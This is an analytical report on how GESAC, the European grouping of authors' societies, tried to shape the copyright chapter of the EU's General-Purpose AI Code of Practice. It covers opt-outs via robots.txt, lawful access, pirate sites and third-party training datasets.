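# GESAC and the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

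## GESAC, the law and the drafting of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that place large AI models on the European market. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after a little over nine months of drafting with nearly a thousand participants. Its copyright chapter, one of three, sets out what companies that train models on text, music and pictures should include in their policies for complying with EU copyright law. GESAC, the European Grouping of Societies of Authors and Composers, tried to influence that chapter, as did authors, publishers, record companies and technology firms.

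GESAC dates from 1990 and has its secretariat in Brussels. Its members are 32 authors' societies in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, including SACEM in France, GEMA in Germany and SGAE in Spain. Together they represent more than 1.2 million authors, composers, writers and music publishers. An authors' society licenses the works of many authors together, collects the royalties and pays them out, so a radio station does not have to bargain with every songwriter whose music it plays. According to GESAC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), lawyers from the member societies prepare its legal positions in a committee called the Madrid Group.

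That business explains what GESAC wants from AI policy. In its annual report for 2024, GESAC (2025) argued that AI developers use so many protected works that collective licensing is the efficient way to pay for them, and that it would reach obscure authors as well as famous ones. It wanted a licensing market with authors' societies at the centre. GESAC has an interest in this argument, since the royalties would flow through its own members. Whether such a market can exist depends on what developers may copy for free.

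### What the law already required

Copying a work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone, including commercial companies, may copy works for this purpose if the works are lawfully accessible and the rightsholder has not reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. Such a reservation is known as an opt-out.

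A developer relying on the exception may copy a song without permission or payment unless the songwriter has opted out by validly reserving her rights, in which case the developer needs a licence. Authors' societies therefore depend on reservations to sell licences to these developers, and a reservation that developers can overlook without consequence gives the societies little bargaining power.

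Neither condition had a settled meaning when drafting began. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, usually opposes rightsholders. Its reply to the second draft, *WG 1* (2025), observed that EU courts had yet to interpret "lawfully accessible". The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, wrote that uncertainties, including arguments over the proper form of an opt-out, were already pushing AI training towards licensing as the default.

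Some rightsholders doubted that the exception covers the training of generative AI. In February 2025, fifteen organisations argued in the European Writers' Council's *Joint Letter by 15 authors' and performers' organisations* (2025) that legislators did not have generative AI in mind when they adopted the exception. The AI Act makes this doubt harder to maintain, because its copyright rule for model providers expressly refers to reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive. That reference would be hard to explain if the exception had no bearing on training.

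Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act leaves the contents of the copyright policy open, as IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* points out. To supply the missing detail, Article 56 has the AI Office encourage and facilitate codes of practice.

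The two duties were handled separately. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) listed the training-data summary among the subjects of the copyright working group and said that the Code could add detail to the template. The AI Office then wrote the template itself and took comments on it separately until 31 January 2025. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs' opening note to the copyright section ties its measures to Article 53(1)(c) alone. Rightsholders therefore had to argue about policy and disclosure separately, though each was of limited use to them without the other. A society that cannot find out which works a developer copied will struggle to prove that the developer ignored a reservation.

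A provider that signs the Code can cite it as evidence that it meets its duties under the AI Act. As the European AI Office explained in the call, this is weaker than the presumption of conformity that would come with a harmonised European standard, and a company that does not sign may show compliance by other adequate means. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. It lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it complies on copyright.

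Courts decide under copyright law whether a particular act of copying infringed anyone's rights, and signing the Code does not settle that question. But the Code indicates how much effort the AI Office will consider enough, which is why people spent months arguing over phrases like "reasonable efforts".

### Nine months of drafting

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office launched a public consultation and invited organisations to join the drafting. It later extended the consultation deadline from 10 to 18 September, according to a notice in the form that the Society of Audiovisual Authors (2024) filled in. The office received almost 430 submissions. Organisations that wanted a seat in the plenary, the assembly of all participants, had to apply by 25 August and be listed in the EU's Transparency Register of lobbyists. Nearly 1,000 people attended the plenary's first meeting, held online on 30 September,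 according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

The AI Office split the plenary into four working groups. Three dealt with the systemic risks of the most advanced models. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright. Its co-chairs were Nuria Oliver, director of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation, for transparency and the law professor Alexander Peukert for copyright. The vice-chairs were Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard, who was appointed specifically for copyright, according to the University of Ottawa. These independent experts drafted the text. Participants commented in meetings or in writing, and the chairs chose which comments to adopt.

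Providers had one channel that GESAC lacked, because in every round the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to their seats in the plenary. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before there was any draft. The AI Office explained that providers are the Code's main addressees, and it promised to share the minutes with everyone. Rightsholders had good reason to dislike the arrangement. But a voluntary code achieves nothing if no provider signs it, so it would have been odd for the chairs not to talk to providers.

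Three drafts followed.

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment | Copyright meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 November 2024 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 17 January 2025 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | Week of 17 March 2025 |

The first round had the tightest schedule. Participants had two weeks to comment, with the working group meetings in the middle, and the chairs still received 354 written submissions (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The second round lasted 27 days, but these included Christmas and New Year. The copyright meeting came two days after written comments closed, so participants had to write before they could put questions to the chairs (European Commission, *Second Draft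 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024).

The third draft came about three weeks later than planned. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said the copyright section kept the second draft's core measures in simpler and clearer form, and promised the final text for May. It appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models took effect.

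Participants submitted written comments through an online survey whose format limited what they could argue. In the survey on the first draft, which survives in COMMUNIA's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they rated each measure and sub-measure on a four-step scale from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator in three separate boxes, each limited to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words). For the second draft, the AI Office merged explanation and suggestions into a single box of 3,000 characters per measure and provided a further box for each indicator.

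Each organisation could reply only once, so GESAC had to fit the views of 32 societies into one form. It could attach documents to its reply on the first draft, but according to the form, the chairs would engage with their content only if it was repeated in the text boxes. Both surveys excluded the training-data summary. These rules suited line-by-line edits much better than the broader argument GESAC wanted to make, that the whole exercise should aim for a licensing market.

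### GESAC's interventions

GESAC made its first public move on 29 October 2024, sixteen days before the first draft, when it and 23 other organisations sent a letter to Members of the European Parliament, the incoming Commissioners and the representatives of the Member States. IMPALA, the association of independent music companies, published the full text and the list of signatories as *Joint Letter of Creators and Rightholders Organisations* (2024). The co-signers included organisations representing record companies (IFPI), book publishers (FEP), journalists (EFJ), film directors (FERA) and scientific publishers (STM).

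They accused generative AI companies of taking their content without authorisation "on an industrial scale" and thereby gaining an unfair competitive advantage. They praised the AI Act and, rather than ask for new law, wanted its two copyright duties, the policy and the summary, made "meaningful" so that rightsholders could exercise and enforce their rights when developers copy works for training. Their stated aim was a "healthy and sustainable licensing market", with payment for creators and rightsholders and effective prevention of unauthorised use.

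The letter does not specify how a rightsholder should express an opt-out, which websites crawlers should avoid or how a complaint should work. This is understandable, since there was no draft yet to criticise. It is more revealing that the co-signers wrote to politicians, bypassing the AI Office and the chairs who were about to produce the text.

Two more joint texts came during the drafting. The first is an open letter dated 27 January 2025 to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, reproduced in IMPALA's *Coalition of rightholder organisations share serious concerns about the 2nd draft* (2025). That copy lists 16 co-signers, but Kroet reported 15 in *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* for Euronews. The difference probably comes from *Rightsholders warn Commission about AI Code of Practice (CoP)* (2025), in which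 News Media Europe refers to itself and "15 other" organisations.

The second is a public statement of 28 March 2025 on the third draft, with no named addressee. The European Writers' Council's *WE ALL can't support THIS* (2025) counts 40 organisations behind it. Both dates coincide with plenary sessions in the calendar of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, at which the chairs were to sum up the round. The January letter came twelve days after its round's deadline for written comments, and the March statement came two days before the deadline for its own round.

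On 19 February 2025, 15 authors' and performers' organisations sent a fourth letter from these months to Virkkunen and to Glenn Micallef, the Commissioner for culture. (AEPO-ARTIS, the performers' body, dates its copy two days earlier.) GESAC did not sign it, although seven of the 15 had signed the October letter with GESAC. The European Writers' Council and its co-signers complained that the AI Office's working method failed to ensure "meaningful stakeholder engagement" and left it unclear who was taking part.

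GESAC complained of a "rather negative position" in the AI Office towards rightsholders' interests, and held that the drafts after the first got worse and disregarded what rightsholders had said. It may well have shared the complaint about method, but it has not said so in anything it has published.

### What is on the record

GESAC says that, besides signing letters, it answered the 2024 consultation in detail, attended the opening plenary, took an active part in the copyright working group and sent written criticism, prepared with the Madrid Group, of the first draft. It says it also drew up a model copyright policy and a model summary template with other rightsholders and presented both to the AI Office. In 2025, by its account, it submitted position papers and detailed comments at each stage and attended all the working groups and plenaries.

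None of these submissions appears to be public. The AI Office promised to keep survey replies confidential, but COMMUNIA published its own, and the Society of Audiovisual Authors published its answers to the 2024 consultation. The annual reports are thus the only evidence of what GESAC submitted. Associations write such reports partly to show their members how much work they have done, but there is no particular reason to doubt the attendance or the filings. We don't know what GESAC asked for on each measure.

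Culture Action Europe's *AI code of practice*, a cultural network's account of the copyright meeting of 21 November 2024, describes pre-selected speakers from both sides giving short statements. One point raised was that providers' policies should go beyond respecting opt-outs and include licensing frameworks and cooperation with collective management organisations, the legal category to which authors' societies belong. This is almost exactly GESAC's position. But the meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, and several other organisations in the room could have made the same point, so the account does not show whether GESAC raised it.

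GESAC's contacts with politicians are better documented, though again mostly by GESAC. Virkkunen spoke at its event in the European Parliament on 29 January 2025, two days after the coalition's letter to her, and, according to GESAC, specifically mentioned the need for a licensing market for AI training. On 20 May Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, president of the international confederation of authors' societies, led a GESAC delegation that met the Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, and Commissioner Micallef. GESAC also arranged a meeting between Ulvaeus and Virkkunen on 23 July. The Code had been published thirteen days earlier, so neither that meeting nor the further joint statement of 30 July could have affected its drafting.

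The joint letters are therefore the best evidence of what GESAC asked for on particular points. They show which demands it signed, when and to whom, but not which sentences it drafted, which it would have liked stronger and which it accepted to keep the other signatories' support. The signatories did not share the same interests on every issue. Film and television producers' associations signed the October letter, while GESAC names pressure from producers as one reason why the Commission may not act against buy-out contracts, under which authors give up future royalties for a single payment. A text that both groups can sign will focus on what they have in common. The October letter calls for a licensing market but does not say that authors' societies should run the licensing, which is the point GESAC makes most often in its own reports.

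## Opt-outs and the dispute over robots.txt

The opt-out measure matters more to authors' societies than any other part of the copyright chapter, because their hopes of selling licences to AI developers depend on it. The chairs based the measure on robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. The coalitions that GESAC joined objected to this in January 2025 and again in March.

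### How robots.txt works

A crawler is a program that goes from page to page on the web and copies what it finds. A compliant crawler first reads the robots.txt file at the top level of each website, which lists the pages that each named crawler should not visit. A lyrics site can use the file to ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay out, and still let in the crawler that feeds Google's search results. The file is only a request, so a crawler that ignores it may still get the pages.

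Web developers created robots.txt in the 1990s to manage search engines' crawlers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that using it to reserve rights is controversial because it was not designed for that. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft* describes one weakness, which is that a site owner cannot give a single instruction to all crawlers that serve one purpose, such as AI training. She can block the AI crawlers she has heard of and miss the rest, or block all crawlers and lose her place in search results.

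COMMUNIA also objects that only whoever controls a website can write its robots.txt, which is often not the rightsholder, and that the file is of little use for works that mostly reach the public outside the open web. Both objections apply directly to music. A newspaper can protect its articles because it runs the site where they appear, but a composer whose songs turn up on streaming services, lyrics pages and fans' blogs would have to persuade each of those sites to edit its file.

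A reservation can also attach to the work. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, worked with the PLUS Coalition to create a data-mining field in the metadata of photographs, so the reservation travels inside the image file to any site that displays it. A website's terms of use can contain a reservation in ordinary prose, and a society can announce one for its whole repertoire, as Sacem did in France on 12 October 2023. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AI data mining* (2023), Sacem was open to AI developers using its songs but wanted them to request authorisation and negotiate terms. Sacem's members hand over their reproduction rights when they join, but according to the post, it is far from obvious that this includes the right to opt out of data mining, so Sacem may need their specific consent before it can license their songs for training.

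### One song under four texts

The table compares the opt-out measure in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its third draft, and the final chapter by Peukert and Castets-Renard, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| | First draft (4.1–4.4) | Second draft (2.6–2.7) | Third draft (I.2.3) | Final text (1.3) |
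|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey robots.txt | Commitment | Commitment, "as a minimum measure" | Commitment, including later versions of the standard | Commitment, including later versions shown to be workable |
| Comply with other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts, in proportion to the provider's size | Best efforts | Commitment |
| Which other opt-outs count | Any appropriate means, in line with widely used industry standards | Any appropriate means, in line with widely used industry standards | Protocols from a cross-industry standard-setting process, or state-of-the-art ones that rightsholders widely use and all sides generally agree on | Protocols that a standards organisation has adopted, or state-of-the-art, implementable ones that rightsholders widely use and all sides generally agree on |
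| Join talks on new standards | Commitment, if the Commission invites them (smaller firms exempt) | Encouragement | Encouragement | Encouragement |
| Keep sites that opt out visible in the provider's own search engine | Commitment | Encouragement | Encouragement | Encouragement |

Between the second draft and the final text, the duty to respect opt-outs other than robots.txt became stronger but applied to fewer of them. Rightsholders also lost the first draft's firm promise on search results. That promise mattered because site owners who fear losing visitors from Google may well choose not to block AI crawlers in robots.txt.

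Suppose a songwriter who belongs to Sacem has given it a clear mandate to opt out for her. A licensed lyrics site posts the words of her song. The site depends on visitors from search engines, so its robots.txt allows every crawler. An AI company's crawler then visits the site.

Under the first draft, a robots.txt file that did not block a provider's crawler gave the provider no reason to stop. The headline commitment, to identify and comply with rights reservations, was unqualified and would seem to cover the one on Sacem's website. But the detailed sub-measure asked only for best efforts to comply with other machine-readable signals, in line with industry standards, and a statement on a society's website follows no such standard. The chairs also encouraged providers to adopt tools for reservations "at aggregate level", which sounds like a register where a society could enter its entire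 repertoire. This might have helped Sacem's members, but the chairs dropped the sentence in the second draft.

The second draft would have left the company in much the same position. A large developer would have found it harder to argue that looking for other signals was too much work, but it would still have had to look only for machine-readable ones. In the third draft, the chairs limited the best-efforts commitment to protocols that had come through a standard-setting process or been generally agreed. Sacem's announcement is not a protocol, so the company could have disregarded it without breaking its commitment.

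The final text drops "best efforts", and providers commit to identify and comply with every protocol that qualifies. This doesn't help the songwriter, because her society's declaration still doesn't qualify. Metadata wouldn't help her either, because lyrics pasted into a web page are plain text, and only the site could add a tag to the page.

So the company can train on her lyrics without breaking any promise in the measure, though it may still infringe her copyright. Peukert and Castets-Renard left rightsholders free to reserve their rights "in any appropriate manner" and warned signatories that they could be liable if they didn't check their policies against national copyright law before copying anything. But she would have to prove infringement in court, and she couldn't rely on the Code to do so.

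### The coalition's demands and the chairs' answer

In the letter of 27 January 2025, GESAC and its co-signers argued that neither the Copyright Directive nor the AI Act limits which technologies rightsholders can use to reserve their rights. They complained that the second draft prioritised blocking individual crawlers over reservations attached to content. They wanted the chairs to stop mentioning robots.txt by name, or at least to make clear that it was only one possible tool.

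The fallback was the more sensible request, because many websites already use robots.txt and without it the second draft would have contained no firm duty to obey any particular opt-out. The co-signers also had different amounts at stake. The newspaper and magazine publishers who signed the letter can at least edit the robots.txt files of their own sites, but most of the authors GESAC represents cannot do so for the sites that carry their work.

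GESAC and a larger coalition made the complaint more forcefully in a statement of 28 March. In the text published by the European Writers' Council, the co-signers said that robots.txt was still the only method providers had to recognise, and that the draft ignored other methods or treated them as optional. They added that providers had no meaningful guidance on how to comply with reservations. "Optional" is a fair description of best efforts, but "ignored" is inaccurate because the third draft expressly mentioned metadata attached to works or locations. The complaint about guidance is better supported, because the measure did not specify which protocols providers should look for.

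COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that, at the meeting on the second draft, the copyright chair justified the chairs' choice by saying that robots.txt was the only technical solution in use on a large scale, and therefore the only one to which providers could commit fully. He kept this position through the drafting rounds, arguing that no other international standard was available. The argument is reasonable, since a company can hardly promise to obey every signal that any rightsholder might invent, and its engineers need to know what to program the crawler to look for.

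Unusually, COMMUNIA sided with the rightsholders. It accepted robots.txt as a sensible minimum for now, but saw no reason why providers could not commit in advance to any machine-readable standard that emerged later. It proposed that the AI Office keep an up-to-date list of such standards. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the new wording as an answer to its calls.

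The allies wanted different things, however. GESAC's coalition defended rightsholders' freedom to choose the form of an opt-out, whereas COMMUNIA wanted standard forms, ideally ones that let a rightsholder refuse generative AI training and still permit other kinds of mining. COMMUNIA also argued that developers should keep an opted-out work out of future training but should not have to remove it from models already trained on it, which it considered technically infeasible. The final measure is much closer to COMMUNIA's position on form than to the coalition's, but it contains no rule on models that providers have already trained.

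Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, objected from the opposite side. *A planned code of practice* (2025), which appeared three days before the March statement, put the share of online content under an opt-out at 25 to 30 per cent and rising. It argued that developers would have to pay for licences to this material or end up with worse models. Large publishers can negotiate such licences, but Bruegel thought the cost of reaching millions of smaller rightsholders would be prohibitive. It also complained that the many different opt-out protocols made reservations hard to detect and interpret. In its view, rightsholders lose nothing when a developer uses their work only for training, so the only economically justified copyright measure is the one against direct reproduction in a model's output.

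GESAC usually answers the point about millions of rightsholders by proposing collective licensing. Bruegel dismissed this in a sentence, arguing that it only moves the work of identifying rightsholders and negotiating with them to an intermediary. That understates what collecting societies do, since they already have members, records of works and a way to pay out money. But the doubts about Sacem's mandate suggest that collective licensing would not remove the problem entirely. Bruegel's claim that training causes no economic loss is weaker. If developers would otherwise pay for licences, as some already do with large publishers, free use costs rightsholders that income.

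### What Article 4(3) requires

The directive's text supports the coalition on its main point. Article 4(3) refers to opting out "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", wording that the European Commission (2026) repeats. Machine-readable means are only an example, and the article names no technology. It also gives the choice to the rightsholder, while whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file. A robots.txt file that allows crawling of a lyrics site is therefore no evidence that the songwriter has waived any rights.

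The word "appropriate", however, weakens the position of a society that relies on a public announcement. Recital 18 of the directive, which guides its interpretation, treats only machine-readable means as appropriate for works that are publicly available online. These include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. The recital mentions unilateral declarations only for other cases. The society could reply that language models can read ordinary prose, so a prose announcement is now machine-readable. Even so, a crawler on a lyrics page cannot determine that Sacem represents the song or that it needs to check Sacem's website.

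The AI Act strengthens the coalition's hand, because its duty to comply with reservations makes no exception for those that lack an agreed protocol. The chairs could answer that the Code only describes how to demonstrate compliance and leaves copyright law untouched. This is correct, but a provider that honours only agreed protocols may still miss valid reservations. On the law, then, the coalition has much the better of the argument. Neither of its two texts proposed a method by which a crawler could recognise a reserved song on somebody else's website, and without one the legal point is hard to put into practice. (GESAC's unpublished model policy may have contained one.)

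Bruegel's criticism applies to the directive rather than the code, because the chairs had no power to abolish the opt-out. Bruegel seems to have recognised this, since it ended by suggesting a fundamental revision of EU copyright law.

### The search for an agreed list

The final measure commits providers to protocols on which all sides generally agree, but no such agreement existed when the Code came out. By early December 2025 the Commission had opened a consultation to reach one, with support from the EU Intellectual Property Office. As SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) explains, the Commission asked which opt-out methods were technically feasible and how widely rightsholders used them. It planned to hold workshops and then publish a list of the agreed protocols, which it would review at least every two years. It extended the deadline for replies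 from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026).

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented field of opt-out schemes, in which TDMRep and TDM·AI exist specifically for opt-outs under Article 4(3), while broader schemes such as C2PA and IPTC PLUS offer opt-outs in their own vocabularies.

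The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. This account comes from *Copyright & AI* (2026), a 2 September post on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry blog with an interest in the dispute. The post rejects all seven methods then under discussion. It objects in particular to TDMRep, which French publishers developed outside any formal standards body, and to metadata, which people can alter and websites routinely strip out. It favours improving established protocols through bodies such as the IETF, the organisation behind the robots.txt standard.

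The warning about metadata deserves attention because a reservation stored there protects nobody if uploading the file removes it. The preference for formal standards is more self-serving. The chairs included the route of general agreement as "a more immediate solution" while standards were being developed, and without it robots.txt could remain the only firm commitment for years. The post also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, but the Commission invited Code signatories by default, so the biggest AI developers could attend in person.

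Requiring general agreement also gives providers some control over their own obligations, because a protocol they refuse to accept is unlikely to qualify, however many authors use it. In June 2026, GESAC objected to a list of protocols that came without clear obligations for providers. The final text does attach a duty for signatories to any protocol that qualifies, so the objection applies more strongly to the rest of the arrangement. For example, the measure does not cover what a provider that finds a reservation on one copy of a song should do with the unmarked copies it has collected elsewhere.

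In October 2026 there was still no common standard. Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for creative works, complained of this in *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, and of disregard for existing tools, including robots.txt. It proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. The paper addressed a separate, wider Commission consultation on copyright, which was open until 3 November according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). A registry might help the songwriter in the example if it listed individual works and developers checked their data against it. It would also bring back something like the tools "at aggregate level" that the chairs had encouraged in November 2024.

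### The case before the Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first case on generative AI to reach it. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind its Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his non-binding Opinion on 3 November 2026. *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) discussed the Opinion on 23 November.

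Szpunar recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained its models on the company's articles. For completeness, he added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he cautioned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional.

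If the judges agree with Advocate General Szpunar about the exception, rightsholders will lose the argument that it never covered generative AI and will depend more on opt-outs that developers recognise. If the judges follow only his advice on admissibility, the matter will stay open. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more Hungarian referrals on generative AI and copyright are already pending.

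## Lawful access, pirate sites and third-party datasets

The Copyright Directive's text and data mining exception covers only lawfully accessible works. A developer that takes a song from an unlawful source therefore needs permission, even if neither the songwriter nor her society has opted out by reserving rights. This rule is valuable to authors' societies because it applies whether or not a crawler detects a reservation.

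Unlicensed copies get into training data mainly when a crawler bypasses a paywall, when a crawler collects files from a pirate site, or when the developer uses a dataset that someone else has compiled. The table gives the operative words of the three drafts and of the final chapter by Peukert and Castets-Renard.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access in general | "commit to ensure that they have lawful access" | "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure that they have lawful access" | No general commitment | No general commitment, but a recital names lawful access as a condition |
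| Paywalls | No specific rule | No specific rule | "not circumvent effective technological measures" that restrict access | "not to circumvent effective technological measures" that restrict unauthorised acts |
| Pirate sites | "reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources" | "reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude widely known websites" that infringe on a commercial scale | "reasonable efforts to exclude" domains that courts or public authorities recognise as pirate | Commitment "to exclude" sites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
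| Other people's datasets | "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract | "reasonable and proportionate efforts to obtain assurances" from the supplier | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the supplier's respect for robots.txt | No commitment |

### The quarrel over "reasonable efforts"

The European Commission's first draft would have required signatories to ensure that they had lawful access. A month later the chairs reduced this to making efforts to ensure it. In their January letter, GESAC and its co-signers objected that the directive requires lawful access, and that trying to obtain it does not meet the requirement. They added that legislators had never discussed such subjective standards.

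The letter was right on the law, because a developer that made every reasonable effort and still copied from an unlawful source has no exception to rely on. But the European Commission's second draft stated that the Code was without prejudice to copyright law, so the effort standard could not have excused an infringement in court. The standard is easier to defend as a description of what a company's internal policy should contain, since no company can guarantee the legal status of every page its crawler visits, a point the letter does not answer.

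COMMUNIA reports that rightsholders, providers and civil society groups all questioned whether the sentence complied with the directive at the copyright meeting in January. Rightsholders thought it lowered their protection, while others, including COMMUNIA, thought it might narrow the exception. COMMUNIA wrote in its survey reply that a developer can arguably satisfy the directive just by not using illegal means to access a work. It argued that a duty to ensure lawful access would go further and raise the cost of compliance.

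The difference matters most for pirate sites, where anyone can open a public page without bypassing access controls. On a literal reading of COMMUNIA's test, the songs there might therefore count as lawfully accessible. COMMUNIA did not draw that conclusion and an authors' society would surely reject it, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

In the third draft, the chairs replaced the sentence with two narrower promises, one on technical barriers and one on pirate sites. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the change. But in a March statement published by the European Writers' Council, GESAC's coalition complained that providers could now claim lawful access just by respecting technical barriers and making reasonable efforts to avoid some pirate sites.

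The final text partly addresses this. It says the two promises "help ensure" lawful access, whereas the third draft said "ensure", so a provider can hardly argue that keeping them is enough. Signatories also acknowledge in a recital that the exception applies "on conditions of lawful access". This wording protects the legal condition but gives the AI Office nothing more to check.

### Paywalls

The promise on paywalls has been firm since it first appeared, with no effort standard attached by the chairs. It refers to "effective technological measures", a term from the 2001 Copyright Directive for technology, such as encryption or a log-in, that controls what people can do with a work.

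The final text also widened the commitment not to circumvent technological measures. The European Commission's third draft referred to measures that restrict access, whereas the final text refers to measures that restrict unauthorised acts. For example, a music streaming service may let subscribers listen to a song but use encryption to stop them saving a copy. Under the third draft, a developer with a paid account might have argued that removing the encryption was no breach because it already had access. The final wording leaves much less room for that argument.

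Still, EU law already prohibits circumventing such measures, so signatories are mostly promising to obey existing law. The promise also doesn't protect works on openly accessible pages.

### Pirate sites

In the first draft, the chairs referred providers to the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. In the second, they replaced this reference with a description of the sites to avoid, which were those that were widely known, infringed copyright on a commercial scale and had no substantial legitimate uses. Each provider had to judge which sites fitted, but a site could qualify before any court had considered it. The third draft added the condition that a court or public authority in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA) had recognised the site as infringing.

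The Swedish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy organisation that did not sign the March statement, criticised this two days after the draft came out. Rights Alliance's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025) argued that AI companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had recognised as one. Because there are many such sites and court cases are slow, companies could, in its view, get essentially all books, games, music, films, television series and sports broadcasts without paying.

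Suppose a site starts offering pirated albums in January and is widely known in the music business by March. An authors' society sues and wins a ruling the following year. Between March and the ruling, an AI company's crawler copies the whole site. Under the second draft, the company should have taken reasonable measures to avoid the site because it was already widely known. Under the third draft and the final text, copying the site before the ruling breaks no commitment. The company must avoid the site after the ruling, but the measure doesn't require it to delete the copies, because the test applies "at the time of web-crawling".

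Rights Alliance was right about the gap, which the chairs did not close, but it overstated its case in one respect. The Code cannot allow anyone to scrape a pirate site, and the society could still sue the AI company for infringement.

The chairs did tighten the duty for sites that a court or authority has recognised as infringing. They removed "reasonable efforts", so a provider that crawls a recognised site breaks its commitment. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin mistakenly keeps the phrase in its summary of the final text, *EU’s General Purpose AI Code*. The firm considers the new requirement that a site infringe "persistently and repeatedly" a slight dilution. That is fair, but the chairs also dropped the requirement that a site have no substantial legitimate uses, so a pirate site can't escape by hosting some lawful files. Replacing "domains" with "websites" may also help when a blocked site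 reopens at a new address.

GESAC's coalition called the set of sites in the third draft "narrow and incomplete", and that description is still reasonable, since only decisions from the EU and the EEA count. In the first two drafts, the chairs encouraged providers to consult official lists in their home countries, but an American company can now disregard an American list without breaching the measure.

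Relying on official recognition is still defensible, because it tells providers which sites to avoid and stops them from blocking lawful sites on a rumour. The final text promises that an EU website will carry regularly updated links to the official lists. COMMUNIA had wanted each provider to publish the pirate sites it excluded, and common public lists would partly serve that purpose. The measure lacks a faster route for notorious sites, such as a provisional listing by an authority while a court case is pending, and neither of the coalition's texts proposed one.

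### Datasets compiled by others

A developer can buy or download a dataset instead of crawling the web itself, and whoever compiled the dataset may have ignored opt-outs or copied from pirate sites.

The second draft covered third-party datasets in the most detail. For a private dataset, the provider would seek assurances from the supplier about the contents' copyright status, lawful access and the limits of the exceptions, then check whether those assurances were plausible. If it could not get sufficient assurances, particularly for a public dataset, it would study the dataset's description and test random samples, but would not have to check every work.

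In January GESAC and its co-signers warned that providers could escape liability "on the back of flimsy warranties" from dataset compilers, who might be based in countries where rightsholders could hardly enforce EU rules. The warning understated the draft's safeguards, because the draft required providers to test the warranties. The draft also could not have removed liability for infringement. But under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property, damages depend partly on whether the infringer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing, so signed warranties could help a provider argue for lower damages.

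The chairs responded by reducing the requirement in the third draft, so that providers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the compiler's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, for example by looking at the compiler's website. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a comparison by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes this as limiting the earlier commitment. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies and had signed both joint texts, criticised the change more strongly in its own *From bad to worse*, saying it eliminated "any meaningful due diligence". The March statement made the same complaint and added that the draft risked guiding providers towards infringement.

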